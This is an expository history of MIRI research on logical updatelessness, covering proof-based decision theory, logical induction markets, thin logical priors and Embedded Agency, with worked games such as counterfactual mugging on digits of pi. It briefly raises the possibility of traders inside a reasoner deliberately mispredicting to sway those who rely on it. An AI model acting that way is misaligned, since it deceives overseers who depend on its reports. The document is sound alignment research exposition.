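In retro blackmail without the chance to rewrite, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm starts with 0 and tries "pay". There is no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. Then it tries "refuse". The researcher's copy of the agent runs the same program and also refuses, so the researcher never releases the virus, and Peano arithmetic can prove this. The algorithm returns "refuse". It doesn't need to be given the location of the agent or its copy, because the proof accounts for both.

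Checking in general whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this requirement in an algorithm meant to define the best policy. They were more concerned that the algorithm handles only outcomes it can prove, which excludes environments that involve chance, and that anything can be proved from a false supposition. For example, suppose a program always returns "low" in a world where "high", "medium" and "low" earn 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return "medium", and therefore also proves that if it did, it would earn 3. If the algorithm checks "medium" before "high", it will select "medium" as the best policy.

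This can't happen when the algorithm is evaluating itself. If it had a proof that it would not return some policy, it could use that proof to rate the policy as best and would then return it, which is impossible if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein took the argument from a 2014 report by Benson-Tilsen. They didn't consider it a full answer, because they also wanted to handle chance. An agent that maximises expected utility would have to estimate the probability of each outcome given that A() = π, but that condition has probability zero for every policy except the one the agent returns. They thought a better understanding of logical uncertainty might help, but noted that no satisfactory theory of it existed.

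### A game that the better predictor loses

Soares and Fallenstein gave one more example of proof-based UDT going wrong, which comes closer to the digit-of-pi problem than anything else in the report. Slepnev had described this game in 2011 as "agent simulates predictor". A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

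The human reasons that the agent will foresee any number and adapt to it, and so writes 9. The agent runs its simulation and learns that the human writes 9. Writing 1 will earn it $1, and any other number will earn it nothing. The proof-based algorithm looks for a way to get $10, then $9, and so on down the list. The best outcome it can prove is $1, so it writes 1 and the human takes $9. (Writing 10 would be a mistake for the human, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it did and would have no reason to write 0.)

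If the human instead faces an opponent that can't simulate anybody and always writes 5, and the human knows this, the best reply is 5 and both get $5. The simulating agent earns $4 less than this opponent, despite being better informed. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power could harm an agent, and suggested that ignorance gives the human something like a "first mover advantage".

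Always writing 5 carries a risk, because some people might write 9 against any opponent. Let q be the probability that the human responds to the kind of agent they face, and 1 − q the probability that they write 9 regardless. An agent that adapts gets $1 in either case. An agent that always writes 5 gets $5 if the human responds and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5q dollars, so always writing 5 is better if q is above one fifth. The agent has to use the q it held before the simulation, because once it has worked out that this human writes 9, writing 5 earns nothing and writing 1 earns $1.

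Policy selection doesn't help here. The agent makes no observations in this game, so each of its policies is just a number, and it learns by calculation that the human writes 9. To do better, it would have to be logically updateless. Soares and Fallenstein presented the game as an example of a flaw in one algorithm and didn't describe the difficulty in terms of logical updatelessness. They then turned to what they called a larger problem, that too much can be proved from false suppositions.

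There is some reason to classify the game under logical counterfactuals instead, a topic the 2014 agenda already included. The human's number depends on what the human believes about the agent's algorithm. If the agent supposes that its algorithm returns 5, perhaps it should also suppose that the human would have known this and written 5. The proof-based algorithm can't do this, because "the human writes 9" is provable, so it stays true under every supposition. A better theory of logical counterfactuals might allow the human's number to change with the agent's.

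But the same remedy would not work for Omega's game. A digit of pi doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, so the digit would stay fixed even under a better theory of what depends on the agent. The player will see a reason to pay only if it gives some weight to the case in which the digit is even.

### Calculated facts in the other two topics

If the decision theory topic lacks a prior for that case, the topic of logical uncertainty is the obvious place to look for one. MIRI's supporting report, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, introduces the subject and its open problems. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein divide the subject into two questions, both about belief.

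One topic is how to assign probabilities to logical sentences. The standard answer in the literature was a probability distribution over complete and consistent theories, each of which makes every sentence either true or false. A reasoner with limited deductive ability can't follow this exactly, because it can't tell which theories are consistent. It can instead use any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and discard it as soon as it finds a contradiction.

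The other question is which prior to start from. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no computation can approximate it. Demski and Christiano had each proposed another, but Soares and Fallenstein thought neither was fully satisfactory. It wasn't even clear which properties a logical prior should have. Soares and Fallenstein described the gradual refinement of such a prior as the whole problem of logical uncertainty in miniature.

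Discarding an assignment when it leads to a contradiction means updating on a calculation. A player in Omega's game who calculates that the digit is odd discards every assignment that makes it even, including all those in which Omega pays out $10,000. This is clearly right for forming beliefs, but doing it when choosing a policy leads the player to refuse.

The agenda therefore doesn't distinguish between using a logical prior to make predictions and using one to score policies. An agent might refine its probabilities for making predictions while keeping an earlier set for scoring policies. It would then need a rule for deciding which earlier set to keep. Neither the agenda's discussion of logical uncertainty nor the decision theory report mentions keeping separate sets or the rule this would require.

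Research on Vingean reflection addressed a different problem that can arise between an agent and its successor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a model in which a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. It shows that the simple approaches fail in one of two ways. The agent may be unable to justify even an obviously safe change to its own code, which is the Löbian obstacle, or it may reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever, which the paper calls the procrastination paradox.

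*Vingean reflection* gives an example of the second failure, a design called Marcello's Waterfall. An agent built this way can trust its future self, so it believes that its future self will achieve the goal and sees no need to act today. Tomorrow's version believes the same, so the goal is never achieved. At least two other designs, Parametric Polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall, avoid the paradox. The supporting report that MIRI released on 15 January 2015 is part of this work, and its abstract is about ensuring that the first agent in a chain reasons reliably about its future versions.

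A full solution to these problems would not resolve the digit-of-pi case. Even if Slepnev's "stupid" agent had a proof that its "smart" successor never makes a mistake in arithmetic and wants money exactly as much as it does, the two would still disagree about paying Omega. The "stupid" agent would trust its successor's conclusions but object to how the successor acts on them.

### Explaining the omission

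Soares and Fallenstein never mentioned logical updatelessness, so they gave no reason for leaving it out. They may have overlooked it or preferred problems that were easier to start on. They may also have left it out because nobody yet had the theory of logical probability needed to state the problem properly.

An oversight might explain details, such as why the footnote about observations doesn't mention calculations, but it is unlikely to explain the absence of the whole subject. MIRI had hosted the workshop on this problem fifteen months earlier, and the participants had started from a construction that Fallenstein had helped to devise. The decision theory report also cites Dai's first post on UDT and Slepnev's number game.

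The criteria for choosing topics don't clearly exclude logical updatelessness. Very few people were working on it, and it was as relevant to self-modifying agents as any topic in the agenda. It would also be risky to leave to a machine, because an agent that has already made its calculations judges policies differently from the agent that built it. It is less clear that the problem was tractable. The workshop participants had found concrete things to try, but their most promising attempt got stuck on the choice of a logical prior.

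The LessWrong thread *New paper from MIRI*, which announced the decision theory report, provides better evidence. One reader objected that nobody can know in general what an agent will do without a halting oracle, and supposed that the subject was turning back into logical uncertainty. Someone who seems to have been one of the report's authors replied that the work involved two problems. The first is to define the best available action, assuming complete information. The writer said that even a definition requiring a halting oracle, logical omniscience and full knowledge of arithmetic would be great progress. Such a definition would need something like logical counterfactuals, but not necessarily logical uncertainty. The second problem is to approximate the definition on a computer with unlimited but finite power, which does require logical uncertainty. The writer expected the second problem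 to be much easier once the first was solved, though the two would probably interact in practice.

Logical updatelessness can't be stated as part of the first problem, because that problem assumes a logically omniscient agent. Such an agent was never unsure of any digit of pi, so it has no earlier state of uncertainty in which paying Omega looked like a good policy. Knowledge can still harm it. In the number game, it too knows that the human writes 9 and settles for $1, and it has no earlier state of ignorance from which it might have chosen something better.

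The missing theory matters at the second stage, where an agent would need a logical prior and there wasn't a satisfactory one. This helps explain why nobody had solved the problem, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agenda doesn't list it, because Soares and Fallenstein were willing to list problems that might have no solution. They included logical counterfactuals, although they wrote in the decision theory report that it wasn't clear whether a satisfactory way of reasoning about them was possible. The order of work described in the thread explains the omission better. If the plan was to define a good decision for an agent that knows all of mathematics, and to deal with limited agents afterwards, a problem that can only be stated for limited agents would naturally wait. So the texts mostly support a deliberate order of work, reinforced by the lack of a usable prior. The evidence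 for that order is a single reply in a discussion thread, and the reply concerns decision theory as a whole.

The abstract of MIRI's annotated bibliography for the agenda stated that the six topics were by no means the only ones relevant to alignment, so the choice of topics does not show that MIRI thought the problem unimportant.

In a note dated 15 July 2016, added to *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI announced that the agenda would appear in a 2017 Springer anthology as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The new title was meant to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel. In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein moved the criteria for choosing topics into the introduction and changed the heading "the value learning problem" to "value specification". They also corrected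 the phrase "self-modification through superintelligence", which had the two terms in the wrong order. The passages on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection are almost identical, and the six named problems are unchanged. The paper still does not discuss choosing a policy before updating on a calculation, although Demski was writing about that problem in the same year.

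## Mathematical models of 2016 and 2017: what logical induction left unsolved

The 2014 agenda listed logical priors as an open problem because nobody had a satisfactory way for a reasoner of limited power to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. On 12 September 2016, MIRI (2016) released a paper with a partial answer, a method called logical induction that gives every mathematical statement a probability and improves the probabilities over time. Researchers could now work out what a precisely defined reasoner would do in games like Omega's. Over the next seven months, they found that an agent built on logical induction would act on whatever it had already learned, and that the method offered no earlier set of beliefs that the agent could sensibly return to.

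### Prices as probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Every statement in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" costs 50 cents on some day, the reasoner gives that statement a probability of one half that day.

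A separate deductive process releases theorems as it proves them. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders, which are computer programs, read the price history and place orders, such as an order to buy three shares in one statement and sell two in another. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to prepare its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, so it can use more computing time on later days.

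On day n, everything a trader has bought and sold so far has a total value under each assignment of true and false that the theorems released by then allow. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a share in some statement φ costs 40 cents and a share in "not not φ" costs 50 cents, although the two statements always have the same truth value. One of the traders in the paper buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the price difference. Here it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 5 cents, gaining 1 cent at no risk. If the gap stayed this wide, the trader would gain a cent every day forever, so in a logical inductor the gap must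 shrink towards zero.

Similar reasoning applies to statements that no efficient trader can check in time. If the market kept charging 20 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" as n increased, a trader could sell a share each time, collect 20 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. So if late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

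The older standard for rational belief is that no bookmaker should be able to offer a reasoner bets on which the reasoner is certain to lose money. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explained that this is far too strong for anyone who isn't logically omniscient, because the bookmaker may know more mathematics. Logical induction considers only efficient bookmakers and lets them win some money, but not unlimited amounts while risking only a limited amount.

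It isn't obvious that such a market can exist, because the traders react to the prices and the prices depend on the traders' orders. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents, when it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only traders whose orders change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

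Their algorithm simulates the efficient traders, adding more each day, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then sets prices at which the large trader would place no orders. A reader of Yuan's article explained that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The prices thus depend on what the simulated traders have computed, which was a problem for anyone who wanted an updateless agent.

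### How much of the 2014 topic this settled

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a method of reasoning about unknown mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that ten others follow. For example, the inductor's probabilities are consistent in the limit, and it learns what its own probabilities are. It also expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Researchers working on Vingean reflection had sought roughly this kind of trust in proof-based systems, where Löb's theorem was an obstacle. However, an inductor's trust extends only to its later beliefs, not to its later choices.

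Soares and Fallenstein had named two problems under logical uncertainty. The first was how a limited reasoner could approximate a probability distribution over complete theories. A logical inductor does this, since its prices converge to such a distribution. The second was which logical prior to start from. "Logical Induction" mostly replaced this question with a criterion for how prices behave in the long run, which many different markets meet. According to one of its theorems, a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on a finite number of days, so the opening prices can be almost anything.

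The algorithm lacks three of the 17 properties. One is becoming certain of a general law after seeing all its instances, which no computable method with consistent limiting beliefs can do. The other two are practical efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "is not a decision-making algorithm" and that it is impractical. They considered the last two properties on the list interesting but unclear cases. One of these was giving reasonable answers about contradictory states of affairs, which an agent would need for logical counterfactuals.

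### Learning without a record

With ordinary evidence, an agent that follows UDT can recover its prior by leaving out its observations. A logical inductor learns partly from the theorems its deductive process supplies, and one could list these and leave them out in the same way. But it also learns from its traders' own calculations, and there is no list of those to leave out.

Benson-Tilsen illustrated this with the binary digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰. Suppose an inductor has only enough of the axioms of Peano arithmetic to define the digit, and has to assign a probability to the digit being 0. On day 10 the probability is at best about one half, because there has been no time to calculate such a distant digit. On day 10¹⁰⁰ it is close to 0 or 1, whichever is correct. The probability has changed, although the axioms have not, because some traders calculated the digit in the meantime and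 bet on it. After that, one can't get a reasonable answer from the inductor about what probabilities it would have assigned if the calculation had come out the other way.

The remaining option is to use the prices from an earlier day. In the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many statements have a price above zero on any given day. On an early day, "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" may both have a price of zero, leaving an agent no basis for comparing the policies of paying and refusing. Choosing a later day might help, but the theorems don't identify a suitable one. Their guarantees concern the long run, and would still hold if the prices on any particular day were replaced with nonsense.

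A later post, *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, considers having the earlier self leave behind an algorithm instead of a table of prices. This removes the gaps in the table, because the later self could run the algorithm on statements the earlier self had never considered. The algorithm would get more time for later positions in a sequence, perhaps a number of steps proportional to n or n² for the nth bit. But if the bit is the parity of a digit of pi and the algorithm gets enough steps, it can calculate the digit, and the later self no longer learns what the earlier self would have thought before the digit was known.

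### Universal inductors and the digits of pi

Garrabrant turned to decision theory as soon as the paper was out. In *Universal Inductors*, dated 14 September 2016 (GreaterWrong, 2016), he wrote that the most fruitful approach was probably to look for a logically updateless version of Dai's UDT. He proposed a kind of inductor that would receive theorems only through conditioning.

A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions, one for each day, over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each position in the string can be matched with a mathematical statement, so that a 1 means the statement is true. A computer must be able to calculate the probability of any opening segment of the string on any day, and these probabilities must form a logical inductor whose deductive process releases nothing. The same inductor can reason about Peano arithmetic or set theory, depending on which theory's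 theorems one conditions it on.

The logical inductor in the original paper is guaranteed to have a proper probability distribution only in the limit. A universal inductor has one every day, so its conditional probabilities are always well defined. This looked like what an updateless agent needed, because if the inductor learned mathematics only by conditioning, leaving out the conditioning would recover a prior.

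The attempt to build an agent this way failed within two months. Garrabrant described the failure in a post that the November listing on GreaterWrong (2016) dates to 3 November 2016. The agent has one part that deduces logical facts and another that chooses a policy. It works as follows:

1. The choosing part considers every available policy. A policy assigns an action, 0 or 1, to each collection of facts that the deducing part might produce.
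2. For each policy, it takes the set of bit strings in which it ends up choosing that policy.
3. It conditions the universal inductor on that set and calculates the expected utility.
4. It selects the policy with the highest expected utility.
5. The agent looks up the facts that the deducing part really produced and takes the action the policy assigns to them.

This is close to Dai's rule, with logical facts in place of observations. Garrabrant thought many things were wrong with it but concentrated on a problem that similar proposals share. The problem is that a universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory one is in, while Omega's game requires uncertainty about what a computation returns.

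If the string lists the digits of pi, a short program can print all of them. A string that matches pi for many digits and then differs needs a longer program, because the program must also specify where they diverge. A powerful universal inductor gives much more weight to strings with short programs, so it assigns the true digit a probability close to 1.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each extra bit of program halves a string's weight. Singling out one position among the first million takes about 20 bits, so a string that differs from pi only there has about a millionth of pi's weight. If Omega then asks for $100 because the digit at that position is odd, the agent refuses, because the policy of paying is almost certain to lose $100 and the chance of a reward adds only about 1 cent ($10,000 × 0.000001). Withholding the axioms of arithmetic makes no difference, because the inductor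 can pick up the pattern from the earlier digits without information about what the string means.

In the same post, Garrabrant defined "logical updatelessness" as updatelessness about computations. When he used the phrase in September, he had not distinguished this from updatelessness about the axioms, which he now called mostly a distraction. He took the same view of early work in logical uncertainty on distributions over complete theories. One of the problems named in the 2014 agenda was about such distributions. A reader defended the early work, arguing that asking what a halting oracle would output had been a useful analogy for asking what a long computation will output.

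Garrabrant's argument about pi is informal, but it relies on a proven property. Garrabrant and colleagues had shown that the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor dominate the universal semimeasure, the standard formal way of giving simple strings more weight. The argument rules out using a powerful universal inductor as the prior. An inductor stopped at an early day would still be unsure of the digit, but it would also be unsure of most other things the agent needs to know.

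### Whether Omega can change a digit

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a later post based partly on a discussion with Demski, draws a different conclusion from the same example. In its version of the game, Omega asks for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had it been 0. The agent uses the limit of a universal inductor and has seen enough early digits to be almost sure of the distant one. It therefore adopts a policy of paying when the digit is 1, since it expects to gain almost $2, but refuses when the digit is 0, since it would expect to lose almost $1.

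If each digit is equally likely, this agent averages $1, while one that always pays averages 50 cents. The result is much like the 2009 argument for updating and has the same weakness. It requires the imagined agent to keep believing that the digit is 1 when Omega pretends it is 0.

Omega might try to change the imagined agent's beliefs as well. But the traders in a universal inductor calculate pi by every efficient method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, ones that work on encrypted numbers, and ones that check themselves for tampering. To make them all return a false digit, Omega would have to alter more and more of the surrounding mathematics. Omega could instead alter only the calculations it finds, but then the outcome would depend on how the agent calculates pi.

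The post compares two inductors that both know the digit is 1. In inductor A, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can't identify. The imagined agent still expects a 1 and would pay, so the real agent gets its reward. In inductor B, Omega finds and changes the traders' calculations. The imagined agent then expects a 0 and refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing. The post concludes that the game is unfair, and that logical updatelessness has more to do with influencing the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

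This strengthens the old objection about the parity of 0. Nesov saw the difference between 0 and a distant digit as one of degree, and in a universal inductor even a distant digit is connected to a great deal of mathematics. But calling the game unfair doesn't remove the conflict between an agent and its later self. As the post acknowledges, Omega may base its prediction on what the agent would have done before it had a chance to rewrite itself, and an agent that rewrites itself only after learning the digit may be too late.

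### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen, in *Index of some decision theory posts*, summarised the missing piece as the question of whether there is a prior over logical facts that is very easy to compute and performs well once an agent updates it on the results of computations. The post on the subject, dated 11 January 2017 in the GreaterWrong (2017) listing, called such a prior a "thin logical prior". The name came from Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, who had also stated the idea more crisply in conversation.

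Benson-Tilsen traced the conflict between an ignorant agent and its better-informed successor to a change in the agent's "caring measure", the weights the agent uses to trade off money in one possible world against money in another. These weights combine how probable each world is with how much the agent values what happens there.

The agent can keep its weights fixed when it is uncertain about a coin flip. When it is uncertain about mathematics, it has to start by giving some weight to logically impossible worlds, because it can't yet tell which worlds are impossible. It also has to learn logical facts to get anything done, and each fact it learns seems to make it stop caring about some of those worlds.

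A thin prior would let the agent learn while its weights stay fixed. Benson-Tilsen wanted it to have four properties:

- *Updateless.* Computing the prior more precisely should not bring in new logical facts. A prior has brought in a fact when it starts to penalise worlds for not satisfying it.
- *Informed about policies.* The prior has to represent the consequences of different policies well enough for the agent to choose among them.
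- *Able to learn from computations.* An agent with more time to think should be able to make use of the results.
- *Thin, not small.* A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent works out once and uses to decide which computations to run, after which those computations decide what to do next. An agent like this is stable, but only in the trivial sense that it does whatever looked best at one moment, which tells its designers little about how it will behave.

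The first two requirements are in tension because an agent needs logical facts to predict a policy's consequences. Facts in the prior from the beginning cause no conflict. An agent that starts out knowing the millionth digit of pi will never pay in a game based on that digit, but no earlier version of the agent would have wanted it to. Benson-Tilsen would accept a prior that was "updateless enough", judged by whether the resulting agent was stable, and even a small prior if people understood it well enough to use it for alignment.

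The simplest mathematical form for such a prior is one probability distribution over infinite bit strings. A more general form is a rule that takes any list o of computational results and returns a distribution P[o], which is the agent's best guess about a world where the computations came out that way. Suppose the rule always satisfies

P[o ∪ {ψ}](φ) = P[o](φ ∧ ψ) / P[o](ψ)

Adding the result ψ to the list is then the same as conditioning on it, and the rule amounts to a single distribution. A rule that violates the equation can treat supposing a result differently from learning it, as in causal reasoning. For example, learning that a barometer has fallen is a reason to expect a storm, but supposing that someone pushed the needle down is not. The general form would let an agent suppose that a digit of pi is even without drawing all the conclusions it would draw from learning this.

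*Doubts about Updatelessness* complicates the question of how ignorant the prior should be. Suppose Omega plays for the same $2 and $1 with a random bit, and the agent may first look at a second bit that matches the first 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the agent looks and adopts the policy of paying only when the second bit is 1, it averages 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or about $0.63. Looking is therefore better, as long as Omega holds the second bit fixed when it imagines the first one being different. If Omega would change the second bit too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

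So the agent should learn everything that stays the same in Omega's imagined case and choose a policy only for the rest. If this carries over to mathematics, the best amount of ignorance depends on what a predictor holds fixed, and a single thin prior may not suit every predictor. The post's theorem uses ordinary probability theory, so it does not prove that the result carries over.

Christiano replied to Benson-Tilsen that the traders' unrecorded learning is an important problem, but that it seemed more natural to study it as a problem about belief. Some traders might have their own aims and deliberately predict badly when doing so would influence whoever relies on the market. Logical inductors are reflectively consistent in the limit, but Christiano would not fully trust their judgments at any finite time, even if they had run for more than long enough to take in every logical fact he knew.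 He was more interested in progress on this problem than in the application to decision theory.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that the version about belief was probably more broadly useful, for example to someone overseeing an AI system who needs to know what it knows. Benson-Tilsen still found the decision problem appealing because it seemed paradoxical that a caring measure should have to change, and this raised the question of whether maximising expected utility might simply be wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Christiano both accepted that the choice of a good thin prior might depend partly on human judgment and so have no purely mathematical answer. Christiano thought that a solution ought to exist if one asked only for a prior that is not "actively bad".

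The two therefore agreed about the flaw in logical inductors but gave different reasons why it deserved attention. Christiano's reason does not depend on Omega, so it would still hold if one decided that paying for an impossible reward is a mistake.

### Two inductors and a hidden bit

On 17 April 2017 Garrabrant turned the decision problem into a small formal model. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes one obstacle concerning actions an agent doesn't take and another called "No Updatelessness for Computations".

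The first obstacle is that an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. A rich trader can therefore persuade it to choose $5 over $10 by betting on what would happen if it took the $10, since those bets are never settled if the agent never takes it. Having the agent occasionally try each action at random provides some evidence, but a random choice can have different consequences from a deliberate one, especially when someone is predicting the agent.

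The second obstacle is a version of counterfactual mugging with these parts:

1. On day n the agent, Aₙ, takes either 5 or 10.
2. There is also a bit, bₙ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It is the truth value of a sentence that Peano arithmetic leaves open, and a random process sets it independently of all the others.
3. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor P. Its deductive process supplies the bit in time, so the agent knows bₙ when it chooses.
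4. The predictor's beliefs come from a second logical inductor Q, which is much more powerful but receives the bits much later. On day n it still gives each value of bₙ a probability of one half. Garrabrant also assumes that Q is perfectly accurate about what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit.
5. The agent's utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000

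The division by 1,000 only keeps the utility between 0 and 1. Before the division, the agent receives the number it takes. If the bit is 1, it also receives a reward of up to 100, in proportion to the probability the predictor assigns to it taking 5 when the bit is 0.

The following sums illustrate the formula, leaving out the division by 1,000 and assuming that the predictor is certain and correct about the agent's policy.

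| Taken if the bit is 0 | Taken if the bit is 1 | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, which earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = 57.5 on average. Garrabrant's agent instead learns to take 10 almost every time. When the bit is 0, no reward is available, so 10 is better than 5. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer influence, so 10 is still better than 5. The agent therefore averages about 10, which is 47.5 less than the best policy earns.

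If the agent could commit itself before learning the bit, it would want to. It would lose 2.5 on average by taking 5 instead of 10 when the bit is 0, and gain 0.5 for each percentage point the commitment adds to the predictor's expectation, so committing is worthwhile if it raises that expectation by more than five percentage points. Garrabrant considered this failure of reflective stability a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for people's ability to understand what the theory's agents will do.

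He also argued that the situation is common. Someone who doesn't know a secret may still refuse to discuss it, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do know one. Poker players face the same problem when their play depends too openly on their cards and so reveals what they hold.

An ordinary Bayesian agent that followed UDT would take 10 only when the bit was 1. Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to combine UDT with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's beliefs don't come with a prior to go back to.

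The model shows clearly that an agent can reason well about mathematics, by the best standard available, and still lose by choosing after it has learned the bit. It gives less support to the claim about computations, because bₙ is unlike a digit of pi. Both values of bₙ are consistent with Peano arithmetic, so nobody has to imagine false arithmetic, and it is reasonable to assume that Q knows what the agent would do with the other value. For a digit of pi, people had disputed that assumption since 2009. Also, bₙ is random, so no trader can calculate it. A universal inductor that had not conditioned on the bit should therefore keep its probability near one half, and the reason Garrabrant's construction failed on the digits of pi would not apply.

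The extension to computed facts depends on Benson-Tilsen's observation that traders learn such facts without leaving a record. The observation is sound for logical inductors, but other methods of reasoning under logical uncertainty may not have the same defect. It is also uncertain how much we can learn about real agents from the models. Asked about the first obstacle, Sam Eisenstat said that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often assume something like a worst case, such as a hostile trader with most of the wealth. Eisenstat expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

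## Where the Embedded Agency text placed logical updatelessness

In 2016 and 2017, researchers discussed logical updatelessness in technical posts for readers who already knew what a logical inductor was. In October 2018, Demski and Garrabrant included it in *Embedded Agency*, a text for newcomers. They first released the text as a series of hand-drawn posts, which opened on 29 October with their *Embedded Agents* (2018). MIRI's *Decision Theory* (2018) followed two days later, and the series closed on 8 November with MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018). In its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), MIRI called the series its new core introductory resource for Agent Foundations, the institute's name for research of the kind in the 2014 agenda. The material also exists as a longer blog text and as a paper, which came out in early 2019. According to the text's reference page, Demski and Garrabrant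 substantially updated all the versions in August 2020.

### An agent inside the world it acts on

Demski and Garrabrant begin with two characters, Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei sees the game only on a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to a given button. Emmy has no screen or controller between her and the world, which is too big for her to model in detail. She can study and improve herself, and she is made of the same material as everything around her.

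The four headings of the text correspond roughly to these four features of Emmy's situation:

- *Decision theory* is about how to choose an action when the choice is itself one more fact about the world.
- *Embedded world-models* is about how to reason about a world that doesn't fit in the agent's head.
- *Robust delegation* is about how an agent can create a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals.
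- *Subsystem alignment* is about how an agent can avoid having parts that work against it or against each other.

Alexei could follow UDT without difficulty because he has no mathematics left to learn, but it is harder for Emmy, who will keep discovering consequences of things she already knows.

In the opening post, Demski and Garrabrant name three major open problems in decision theory. One is logical counterfactuals, or how to reason about taking action B when you can prove that you will take action A. Another is how to handle environments that contain copies of the agent or reliable predictions of it. The last is logical updatelessness, which they define as the problem of combining "the very nice but very Bayesian world" of Dai's UDT with "the much less Bayesian world of logical uncertainty".

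"Bayesian" here describes an agent that starts with a complete collection of possibilities and learns by ruling some of them out. The definition names two theories that don't fit together but omits the symptom, that an agent loses money by acting on what it has calculated. Demski and Garrabrant list logical uncertainty as an open problem under a different heading, embedded world-models, so anyone who wants to work on logical updatelessness needs a theory that the text treats as unfinished.

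The decision theory part has a longer list of seven problems: counterfactuals, reasoning about copies of oneself, reasoning about other agents more broadly, extortion, coordination, logical counterfactuals and logical updatelessness. Logical updatelessness is again last, but this time the text doesn't define it.

Embedded Agency gives a detailed example of the problem with counterfactuals, the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It takes the $5 if its search finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to some amount and that taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. Otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" would qualify. If such a proof existed, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second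 half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10 and anything follows from a false supposition. So one can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem the statement is then provable, and an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant's example of updatelessness uses a playing card. They give no example of an agent going wrong because of a fact it calculated.

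### Keeping a secret from Bob

Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

Bob's losses give him a reason to be honest. If he really believes that the card is high with probability q, stating p costs him q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² on average, and this is smallest when p = q. He is in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons. If he knows her policy, the results are as follows:

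| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show the card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

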